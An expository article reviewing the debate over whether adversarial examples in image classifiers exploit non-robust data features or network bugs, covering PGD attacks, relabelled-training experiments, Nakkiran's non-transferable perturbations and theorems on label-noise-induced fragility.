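# Evidence that some adversarial examples are bugs rather than features

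## The claim that adversarial perturbations are features of the data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer, although people still see the original class. The change is called a perturbation. The best-known examples are images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a strong image classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon.

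Explanations of adversarial examples fall into two groups. In one, the perturbation exploits a bug, which is a fault in the trained network or in how people trained it. In the other, it exploits a feature, which is a real pattern in the data that helps predict the label but that people do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and based much of their argument on an experiment that other researchers have since repeated and disputed.

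### How an attack finds the perturbation

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y for image x. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which a small change to the pixel values would raise the loss fastest.

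The perturbation can be no larger than a set limit, ε. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes may not exceed ε.

Tiny changes to pixel values can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and the attacker changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the sum, the sum rises by εmn. With 3,072 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an average weight size of 0.02 and an ε of 8/255, the sum rises by about 1.9, though each pixel value changes by only 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

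The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a yardstick for robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

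Here $x^t$ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all perturbations within the limit ε, and the projection Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step goes too far. For an L2 limit, attackers usually rescale the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

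The update above raises the loss on the correct label y without aiming for a particular wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and lowers the loss on t, so the plus sign becomes a minus and t replaces y. Targeted attacks matter most for the question of bugs and features because we can ask whether a perturbation towards "cat" contains any features of cats.

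In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and found that an example made for one network often transfers, meaning that it also fools a separately trained one. In their tests on handwritten digits, perturbations built for a network with two layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of images in a network with two layers of 100 units, while somewhat larger random noise caused none. The rate in the opposite direction was only 6.6%, but transfer also occurred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. This overlap would be hard to explain if each network had its own accidental weak spots.

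### Useful features, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues explained the overlap by the data that the networks have in common. In their framework a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a score for how furry the pictured thing looks, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly:

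$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

The average runs over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the images come, so a useful feature predicts labels on new images and not merely on the training set. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\,\big] \ge \gamma$$

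A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ from zero upwards.

Suppose cats have label +1 and dogs −1. A score for ear shape equals +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog, so its usefulness is 1. If no allowed perturbation can move that score by more than 0.1, its worst-case usefulness is at least 0.9, and it is robust. A score for some faint texture is also +1 or −1, and it has the right sign on 90% of images, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But the texture score adds up small contributions from every pixel, and an allowed perturbation can move it by 2. Its worst-case usefulness is then 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which means that under attack it indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two scores, because both reduce the loss. An attacker can fool the resulting network just by flipping the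 sign of the texture score, and a person will still see the same cat.

Robustness in this sense is relative to the limit that people choose. With a large enough ε, ear shape would count as non-robust too.

### Two worlds and their predictions

Ilyas et al. described the alternatives to other researchers as two possible worlds, which Nakkiran (2019) discusses in his response, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit directions that are irrelevant to classifying real images, and they occur because the network behaves badly on inputs unlike its training data. In World 2, they exploit directions that are useful for classification, so a perturbation that changes the network's label from "dog" to "cat" contains something characteristic of cats.

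The two worlds lead to different expectations about transfer. In World 2, networks trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that flips such a feature should fool all of them. In World 1, a perturbation made for one network has no particular reason to fool a second. (It might, if a common training method gave both networks the same fault, so transfer by itself is weaker evidence for data features than it first appears.)

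The two worlds also differ in what a new network could learn from adversarial examples. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's published reply to its critics, explains the difference. In World 1, a network puts a large weight on some quantity that is of no use for natural images, so an attacker can produce either answer by nudging that quantity up or down. A second network trained on the attacker's images would learn to depend on the same useless quantity and would fail on ordinary pictures. In World 2, the second network would learn something that works on them. World 1 would be better news for engineers, since robustness might then follow from removing faults such as overfitting.

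### The relabelled-training test

Ilyas and colleagues turned this difference into an experiment. On CIFAR-10 it goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the normal training set. They used a ResNet-50, a common design for image networks.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t. In the random-label version, draw t at random from the ten classes. In the shifted-label version, always take the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
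3. Run targeted PGD against the classifier until it assigns the image to t. The L2 limit was 0.5, with 100 steps of size 0.1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the picture, would move each pixel value by only about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
4. Store the perturbed image with t as its label and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network, from scratch, on these relabelled images only.
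6. Measure its accuracy on ordinary, unperturbed test images with their true labels.

To a person, every image in the shifted-label version of the new training set looks mislabelled. In the random-label version, about nine in ten do, because the random label is sometimes the correct one. The new networks scored much higher on the test images than the 10% accuracy that guessing would give. As a control, the researchers also made perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier, which had been trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples so that it would resist them.

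| Training set for the new network | Perturbations made against an ordinary classifier | Perturbations made against an adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random target labels | 63.3% | 25.2% |
| Labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 5.8% |

For comparison, a network trained on the normal CIFAR-10 images reached 95.3% accuracy. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, networks reached 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

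The shifted-label result is the more striking of the two. Every cat in that training set has the label "deer" and a perturbation towards "deer". A network could fit the labels by learning that cat shapes mean "deer", and so on for the other classes, but it would then get every class wrong at test time. To classify an unperturbed deer correctly, it must have learned to recognise something in the perturbations that ordinary deer pictures also contain. A good test score therefore appears to show that the perturbations themselves contain predictive signal, because nothing else in the training pictures both matches the labels and helps on the test set.

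The researchers also counted how often the new network followed the misleading rule, for example by answering "deer" for an ordinary cat. It did so on 16.2% of test images and gave the true class on 43.7%. It gave neither answer on the remaining two fifths, so the signal is real but far from sufficient. The control used images perturbed against an adversarially trained classifier, which seldom changes its prediction under such small perturbations. A network trained on these images followed the misleading rule 65.5% of the time, so without useful signal in the perturbations, the new network learns what the pictures visibly contain.

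*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reimplemented the experiment and reproduced the effect. The strength of the effect varies with the set-up. With a smaller network and different attack settings, Nakkiran obtained 33.2% accuracy on true labels for L2 perturbations and 23.7% for L∞ perturbations. In the L∞ case, the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often, on 40.4% of images, so networks do not always rely more on the hidden signal than on the visible one.

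Some evidence also links the test to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images made with the ResNet-50. When the same designs were given ordinary training instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the shifted-label images. One would expect this if both effects come from shared non-robust features, but five designs is a small sample.

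### Objections to the test, and the claims the authors disown

Part of the random-label result may come from robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear model on only the robust features of the random-label images, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set. This suggests that the attack had slightly moved visible features towards the target class. With shifted labels, the same procedure gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point and replied that they had designed the shifted-label version largely to exclude such leakage, since robust features there favour the wrong answer.

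Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, interpreted the test as distillation, in which a new network trains on an old network's outputs and so recovers what the old one learned. He trained a network only on another network's mistakes on unperturbed images, and it still reached 49.7% accuracy on the true test set. The original authors replied that distillation of features is exactly their hypothesis: if the old network's adversarial examples had relied on useless quantities, the new network would have inherited those and generalised badly. This is a good reply to the idea that the result is an empty artefact. But Wallace's experiment shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbation, so success at the test should be interpreted carefully.

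The formal definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. It includes the sum of a robust, useful score and a fragile, useless one, because an attacker can overturn the sum by changing only the useless part. The authors argue that the shifted-label test rules this out as an explanation of their results. If the features were such sums, the attack would flip only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images.

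The paper's title suggests a stronger thesis than its authors defend. In their reply, they listed two claims they did not intend. The first is that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They pointed to earlier theoretical work in which overfitting to a finite sample, or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, produces adversarial examples, and a footnote in the paper leaves room for other causes. They do maintain that fixing such faults will not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also learn non-robust features. The second unintended claim is that the dataset alone is responsible. A useful non-robust feature may exist in the data but be learnable only by certain kinds of network. They hold that the data play some part, because they could make ordinary training produce a more robust classifier by changing only the training images.

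Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network but rarely transfer to others, concluded that adversarial examples arise from both bugs and features, and the authors agreed that his examples were bugs. The remaining dispute is about how much each source explains. The relabelled-training test is poorly suited to settle it because it gives one accuracy figure for a whole training set. A score of 43.7% could arise if every perturbation contained a little predictive signal, or if some contained a lot and the rest none.

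## Perturbations built to fool one network and no other

If some adversarial examples are bugs, a training set made entirely of them should fail the relabelled-training test. To build such a set, Nakkiran altered the attack to avoid whatever other networks respond to and checked that the perturbations no longer transferred. He then trained new networks on the perturbed images.

### How the attack spares other networks

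Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a picture of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue background, so following the gradient towards "plane" probably makes the picture a little bluer. Blueness helps to identify planes, so a network trained on the altered picture could learn a useful feature from it. Nakkiran called this feature leakage. He pictured the gradient as the sum of a feature component, which runs along the set of realistic images, and a random component, which leads away from it. PGD steps along both, and he wanted an attack that would step only along the random one.

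Nobody can separate the two components by examining a single network, but comparing networks gives an estimate. Networks with the same design and training data should respond to many of the same features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a simple shared direction, the difference between the average images of two classes, and perturbations along it do not depend on any particular model. A direction that changes only one network's output is more likely to be an accident of that network's training.

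Nakkiran trained one ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, as the network to attack. He then trained ten more from fresh random starting weights. Write f for the attacked network, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ for the others, and L(f, x, y) for the loss of network f on image x with label y. With true class y and target class $y_{\text{targ}}$, each step of the attack is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} - \alpha\left[\nabla_x L(f, x^{t}, y_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i, x^{t}, y)\right]\right)$$

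The attack lowers the target network f's loss on "plane" plus the average loss of the ten other networks on "dog". The first term alone would give ordinary targeted PGD. The second term penalises any change, such as a bluer background, that makes the other ten less likely to predict "dog". Each step takes the sign of the combined gradient or rescales it, as in ordinary PGD.

The ensemble part has little effect at first. Nakkiran used cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the given label. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Before the attack, the ten networks mostly give "dog" a probability close to 1, so the first step is almost an ordinary PGD step. The gradients from these networks grow only when the perturbation starts to fool them too, and those gradients then push the image back towards "dog".

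In a footnote, Nakkiran mentions an alternative that removes the shared component more directly. It subtracts the ensemble's average gradient towards the target from f's own, and steps against the result:

$$\nabla_x L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i, x, y_{\text{targ}})$$

An idealised case shows why this should work. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part common to all of them and a private part of length b, with the private parts at right angles to each other. The average over ten networks is then the common part plus a remainder of length b/√10, or about 0.32b. Subtracting this average from f's gradient removes the common part and leaves f's private part, slightly altered by the remainder.

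Nakkiran reports that this version works well for small ε, while the version he adopted is easier to optimise at larger ε. He doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from the losses. The subtracted gradients stay large even when all ten networks give "plane" a very low probability, so they keep competing with the attack on f. In the adopted version, the ensemble's gradients shrink once the ten networks confidently predict "dog" again.

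### Transfer and training results

Nakkiran tested his perturbations on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used in the attack, because success against the ten networks in the ensemble could have come from exploiting their individual quirks. He counted a transfer only when the new network predicted the target class. He also repeated the relabelled-training test with shifted labels, so that cats were labelled "deer".

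| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training on the perturbed images | Accuracy on shifted labels after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

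All the attacks took ten steps. The L∞ limit was 8/255 with steps of 2/255, and the L2 limit was 2.5 with steps of 0.5. This L2 limit is five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 training sets. It also allows larger changes than the L∞ limit, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of only 1.74. The larger changes may partly explain why ordinary PGD transferred more often under L2.

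With this attack, transfer under L∞ falls from 52.1% to 0.8%, while success against f falls by one percentage point. So nearly every image has a perturbation that fools f but hardly ever has the intended effect on a new network, within the same distance limit as the PGD perturbations that often transfer. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features but that "bugs are abundant as well".

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* had already constructed a task in which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. That failure has an obvious explanation, since the two models belong to different mathematical families. Nakkiran's networks had the same architecture and task but different random starting weights, so a perturbation that fools one but not another must depend on something that varies between training runs.

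The transfer figures count only the intended wrong answer, so they would not include a case where a new network called the perturbed dog a frog. A rate of 0.8% therefore doesn't show that new networks still recognised the dog in the other 99.2% of cases.

The training results agree with the transfer results. A new network trained on Nakkiran's perturbed images classifies ordinary cats as "deer", the label cats had in its training set, and almost never as "cat". It seems to have learned from the visible animals, or at least from features that accompany them, and to have gained nothing useful from the perturbations.

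### Features that cancel out

The shifted-label score is not enough to support this conclusion. The ensemble part of the attack pushes the image towards its true class. It may do so by steering the perturbation away from features altogether, as Nakkiran intended. But the attack could also add features of the target class and outweigh them, for the other networks, with extra features of the true class. Nakkiran does not discuss this possibility, and what follows is inferred from the form of his loss.

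A perturbation can fool one network and no other even if it consists entirely of data features. Suppose that one texture is typical of deer and another is typical of cats, and that both are real features of the data. The attacked network gives the deer texture a weight of 1 and the cat texture a weight of 0.5, while the other networks have these weights reversed. An attacker adds three units of each texture to a picture of a cat. In the attacked network, the evidence for "deer" rises by 3 and the evidence for "cat" by 1.5, a net gain of 1.5 for "deer". In every other network, the net gain of 1.5 is for "cat".

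The shifted-label test would miss this. Every training picture labelled "deer" would show a cat with some added deer texture and some added cat texture. The new network would learn from both the cat shape and the cat texture to answer "deer" for cats. This could easily outweigh whatever it learned from the deer texture, and its accuracy on true labels would fall well below the 10% expected from guessing. An attack that added no features would give a similar score, because it would also leave the cat intact under the label "deer".

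A below-chance score on shifted labels is compatible with a fair amount of learnable signal about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues saw this in practice in a control with an adversarially trained classifier. Its score on shifted labels was about as low as Nakkiran's, but its score on random labels was well above chance.

The accuracy on shifted labels also doesn't show whether the perturbations still contained features of the target class. If the images had no perturbations, shifting the labels would amount to renaming the classes, and a network should match the shifted labels about as often as an ordinary network matches the true ones, around 95% for a good CIFAR-10 classifier. Nakkiran's networks matched the shifted labels 75.9% and 70.8% of the time, so the perturbations must have interfered with learning. Leftover features of the target class could do that, but so could a meaningless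 distortion present in training and absent at test time.

### The same attack with random labels

Random target labels separate the two explanations much better. When the attacker draws the target at random, neither the animal in the picture nor any extra features of its class predict the label. A deer texture added to every picture labelled "deer" would then be one of the few reliable guides to the label. The new network would tend to learn that texture, which would help it recognize ordinary deer.

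Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran this version in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, using ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and an ensemble of four networks. Their attack follows Nakkiran's, except that they applied the ensemble loss to the networks' averaged output, while he averaged the networks' separate losses. The results below are accuracies on ordinary test images with their true labels, and the last row repeats the 2019 control result.

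| Perturbations in the training set | Random target labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| PGD with the ensemble term, Crawford and colleagues | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| PGD against an adversarially trained classifier, Ilyas and colleagues | 25.2% | 5.8% |

The random-label accuracy of 11.3% is the best single piece of evidence that Nakkiran's construction produces bugs. Ordinary perturbations raised accuracy 52 points above chance, but those made with the ensemble term raised it only 1.3 points, so by this measure about 97% of the learnable signal was gone. If the attack mainly worked by adding features of the target class and outweighing them with features of the true class, random-label accuracy should have stayed well above chance, as it did for the adversarially trained classifier. The shifted-label scores, 7.8% and 5.8%, would have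 ranked those two sets of perturbations in the wrong order.

Any accuracy above 10% may or may not come from features of the target class. Crawford and colleagues warn that some non-robust features may still leak into perturbations made this way, and that removing them completely could be difficult in practice. If the random draw sometimes picks the true class as the target, as it did in the original experiment, both parts of the loss push those images towards their true class. These images then have exaggerated features and correct labels, which might also teach a new network a little. The 1.3-point gap in one reported result is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

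Even with more precise numbers, this test could not show that the perturbations contain no signal. Large networks can memorise a training set with random labels, so a network might fit these images without learning a weak signal in the perturbations. The 11.3% accuracy shows only that a network gains very little from these images in practice. The paper also does not state the perturbation size for these training sets, so its percentages can't be compared directly with Nakkiran's.

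A perturbation could also use data features by removing them, for instance by weakening whatever marks the picture as a cat. Relabelled training would not detect this, because a network learns nothing about deer from a missing cat feature. The ensemble term partly guards against such removal, since the other networks must still classify the picture as a cat. It can't prevent the removal of a feature that only the attacked network relies on.

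### Networks of other designs

Nakkiran made and tested his perturbations with ResNet18s only. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, noted that nobody knew whether his method would work across designs, and built a similar attack to choose which networks to fool and which to spare. It raises the loss on the true label for the networks under attack and lowers it for the protected ones:

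$$L^{*} = \sum_{i \in \text{attacked}} \lambda_i L(f_i, x, y) - \sum_{j \in \text{protected}} \lambda_j L(f_j, x, y)$$

The weights λ set how much each network counts, and the attacker maximises L\*. The attack aims for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Wang and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 32, evidently on the 0-to-255 scale, which is four times Nakkiran's L∞ limit. They chose the larger limit because larger perturbations transfer more, giving the method more transfer to suppress. Changes of that size may well be visible.

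The experiments used three network designs, ResNet-50, VGG16 and DenseNet121. On CIFAR-10, ordinary perturbations made against ResNet-50 also fooled VGG16 on 74.8% of images and DenseNet121 on 79.8%. When the attack was designed to avoid fooling those two networks, the rates fell to 1.1% and 1.6%, while ResNet-50 still failed on 98.4%. The same method could fool an adversarially trained network without fooling its ordinarily trained counterpart. In those tests, it reduced the ordinary network's error rate on CIFAR-10 from between 18% and 28% to below 0.5%.

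However, these rates apply to networks that the attacker used while making the perturbation. Wang and colleagues also tried to protect a network by using a stand-in for it. When the stand-in had the same design but its last layer had been reset and it had been retrained, the protected network failed on 3% to 11% of CIFAR-10 images. With stand-ins from the same family, such as VGG11 and VGG19 in place of VGG16, it failed on 13% to 42%, and two stand-ins protected it better than one. Same-family stand-ins helped much less on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 that failed on 37.9% of ordinary transferred examples still failed on 28.5% in the best case.

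The protection therefore works well for close copies of the consulted networks and weakens as the designs diverge. Nakkiran measured the 0.8% rate on other ResNet18s, and it may not hold for a VGG16. Some of his perturbations might fool networks of other designs, either because those networks learned a feature that ResNet18s usually miss or because they have a fault similar to the target network's.

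Wang and colleagues lean towards the feature explanation. They suggest that an attacker can control non-transfer by identifying features that one model has learned and others have not. They trained a separate classifier to predict, from a perturbation alone, which of two networks it would fool: both, neither, only the first, or only the second. The four outcomes were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Classifiers trained separately for each image class were right on 91% to 92% of new perturbations. Whether a perturbation transfers evidently depends on a recognisable pattern in it. But the pattern could reflect a fault as easily as a feature, because the experiment did not test whether it helps to classify real images.

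If the features explanation also applied to Nakkiran's perturbations, they would contain real data features that one ResNet had learned and the others had missed. The random-label training experiment is evidence against this. The attacked network there was a ResNet-50, so networks of that design could learn such features, and a training set in which the features predict the label should encourage a new network to learn them. But the new network reached 11.3% accuracy. The perturbations could still contain features that only a rare training run finds, but those features would have to be very hard to learn even when they are the best available clue to the label.

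### The original authors' reply

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that these adversarial examples are bugs and argued that the result strengthens their account. Their comparison of five network designs had already linked transfer to learning from the shifted-label images. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting only cases in which the second network gave the intended wrong class, and the pattern held. Engstrom and colleagues then added Nakkiran's perturbations to the original plot. These perturbations hardly transfer, networks learn hardly anything from them, and the new point "fits neatly onto the trendline".

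The agreement is informative because the added point comes from a different kind of comparison. The five original points use one set of perturbations and vary the network, while Nakkiran kept the network design fixed and varied the perturbations. Still, it is only one point, at the bottom corner of the plot. If shared features cause transfer, a new network should always learn something from perturbations that transfer. A counterexample would be a new network learning nothing from perturbations that transfer well, perhaps because all the networks have the same fault. Nakkiran's attack suppresses transfer from the start, so it could not have produced one.

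In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues also address the idea that PGD merely leaks a few features into perturbations that are otherwise bugs. They argue that if the leak were small, a network trained on shifted-label images would rely mostly on the visible animals and predict the shifted class, whereas their network predicted the true class more often. This result does not hold generally, since Nakkiran's own runs with ordinary PGD gave the same result under L2 but the opposite under L∞.

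Nakkiran's results don't contradict the original authors' practical point that repairing such faults would leave the feature-based attacks in place. But a network that had stopped using non-robust features could still have faults of its own, and nearly every image Nakkiran tried was close to such a fault.

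## Fragile classifiers from label noise in data that can be classified robustly

Nakkiran's attack finds faults in networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show where the faults come from. In the same response, he describes an artificial task called "adversarial squares" in which the cause is known. The classifier only has to tell white pictures from black ones, but it becomes fragile because some of its training labels are wrong.

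### White squares and black squares

Each picture has 3,072 values, the same number as a CIFAR-10 image. White is +1 and black is −1. Each value gets its own random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and one picture in ten has the wrong label.

A linear rule solves this task by adding up all the values and outputting "white" if the total is positive. Every value in a white picture is at least 0.9, so an L∞ change smaller than 0.9 can't make the total negative. The rule's output differs from a tenth of the labels, but only because those labels are wrong.

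Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), until it matched 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 then flipped its classification of almost every test picture, whereas the linear rule withstands changes 90 times as large.

These adversarial examples are bugs. A change of 0.01 barely affects the brightness, which is the only feature that predicts the label. The pixel noise is independent of the colour, so no pattern in it could help classify a new picture.

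### From memorised labels to fragile answers

The network fitted nearly all of the roughly 1,000 wrong labels in its training data. Its output therefore has to switch from "white" to "black" between correctly labelled white pictures and a mislabelled one nearby. According to Nakkiran, this requires a high Lipschitz constant, which means that the output can change a lot when the input changes a little.

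The effect requires both wrong labels and pixel noise. If every label were correct, colour alone would fit the whole training set, and the network would have nothing to memorise. Pixel noise makes each picture unique, so the network can pick out the mislabelled ones. Without it, all the white pictures would be identical, and no function can give the same picture two different labels.

A network that Nakkiran stopped training after one epoch was robust. Early in training, nine in ten labels push the network towards the colour rule, whereas it can fit a wrong label only by using the noise in that particular picture. One epoch is about 79 updates at his batch size of 128, which is evidently enough to learn the colour rule but too few to memorise the wrong labels.

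However, sharp changes close to the mislabelled pictures can't be the whole explanation. A typical test picture is about 0.19 away from the nearest mislabelled picture of its colour, because two noise patterns of 3,072 values almost always differ somewhere by nearly the maximum of 0.2. A change of 0.01 covers only about a twentieth of that distance.

A simplified calculation, which is not in Nakkiran's response, suggests how the damage could spread. Suppose the network stores the noise pattern of each mislabelled white picture. It compares a new picture with a stored pattern by multiplying their corresponding noise values and adding the products. A picture scores about 10 against its own pattern and close to 0 against any other.

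If the network kept a separate detector for each pattern, a change of 0.01 could raise a score by only about 1.5. If it instead added all of the about 500 patterns into one set of weights, the average weight would grow from 0.05 to about 1. The same change would then raise the score by about 32, three times the gap between a memorised picture and an ordinary one. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows that fragility can depend on how a network memorises wrong labels as well as on whether it does.

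The stored patterns come from the training set, so two networks trained on the same squares might have the same weakness. Perturbations could then transfer between them without using any feature of the data.

### Is the definition of a non-robust feature empty?

Nakkiran claims that the squares have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the geometry of the data. He rejects the 2019 definition as vacuous. It allows any function of the image to be a feature, and he argues that every distribution then has non-robust features, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

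This argument is easy to test on the squares. Let f be +1 when the linear rule outputs "white" and −1 when it outputs "black". Let g equal f on every picture that the task can produce, and −f on all other pictures. The two functions agree on the data, so they have the same usefulness, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

An attacker can change the sign of g by pushing one noisy value outside its permitted range. Of the 3,072 noisy values, at least one is practically always within 0.01 of the edge of its range. For changes of 0.01, worst-case usefulness is still 0.8 for f but −1 for g, so g counts as a useful, non-robust feature.

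The same construction works whenever the data have a useful feature and an attacker can reach images that never occur in the data. If the data fill the whole space with a continuous density, g can differ from f on a zero-probability set that has points arbitrarily close to every image. Nakkiran is therefore right about the formal definition, except for distributions in which nothing predicts the label. The definition is informative about a dataset only if it is restricted to functions that networks actually learn.

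The objection weakens the relabelled-training test much less. That test rules out g for the same reason that it rules out sums of a useful score and a useless one. An attack on g would only push pictures out of the permitted range, and a second network could learn nothing useful from that.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the squares as a demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They also used the squares to support their own position. Standard networks do not become vulnerable on this task without label noise or overfitting, so vulnerability must depend partly on the dataset, not only on the network's design and the training method.

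That inference is sound, but the dataset plays a different role here than in their main argument. The squares contribute wrong labels, which predict nothing about new pictures, while the 2019 experiments concern patterns that predict the label.

### Theorems about fitting wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that the problem affects every classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly, whatever its design. Suppose a finite set of balls of radius ρ, with centres ζ, contains at least a share c₁ of the data. Each ball holds at least c₂/|ζ| of the data, and all the points in a ball have the same true class. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training samples m satisfies

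$$m \ge \frac{|\zeta|}{\eta\, c_2}\log\frac{|\zeta|}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, perturbations of size 2ρ can fool the classifier on at least a share c₁ of the data. With that many samples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled training point. Any test point in the same ball is at most 2ρ away from it, and the classifier gives the wrong answer there.

For the squares, two balls of radius 0.1 around pure white and pure black contain all the data, so |ζ| = 2 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. With η = 0.1, 106 training pictures are enough to guarantee with 99% probability that every picture is vulnerable to a change of 0.2. Nakkiran's network failed under changes a twentieth of that size, so the theorem explains why some fragility is unavoidable but not why the network was so fragile.

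Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped the requirement that each ball contain a single class. Take any closed, bounded region C that holds a share μ(C) of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f that fits the training labels satisfies

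$$R_{\rho}(f) \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mu(C)$$

where $R_{\rho}(f)$ is the share of the data on which a perturbation of size ρ can produce a wrong answer.

For images, N is so large that, by Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate, the guarantee for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ samples at ρ = 0.2. Yet experiments with 50,000 samples already show a strong effect. Paleka and Sanyal also constructed a task in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy samples and stays robust, giving wrong answers only at the exact mislabelled points, so no general theorem can close this gap.

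Trained networks evidently memorise wrong labels less locally. When Paleka and Sanyal trained a small network on 50 points with a tenth of the labels flipped, the resulting errors extended far beyond the mislabelled points, mostly in a direction in which the data hardly varied.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, later explained the effect of noise more precisely for linear regression with enough parameters to fit every noisy training value. They studied the solution with the smallest weights, in a setting where its ordinary prediction error falls to zero as the sample grows. Unless the noise is very small, this solution's worst-case error under perturbations of a fixed size grows without limit as the sample grows. For perturbations of length α, that error is at least α² times the squared length of the weight vector, and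 fitting noise makes the vector longer. Without noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights and can't be longer, so Hao and Zhang conclude that the estimate stays robust.

In Hao and Zhang's setting, noise makes the error of a perfect fit grow without limit. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) is consistent with this despite its title, because a perfect fit to clean data can be less robust than a regularised fit, one that penalises large weights, while its error stays bounded.

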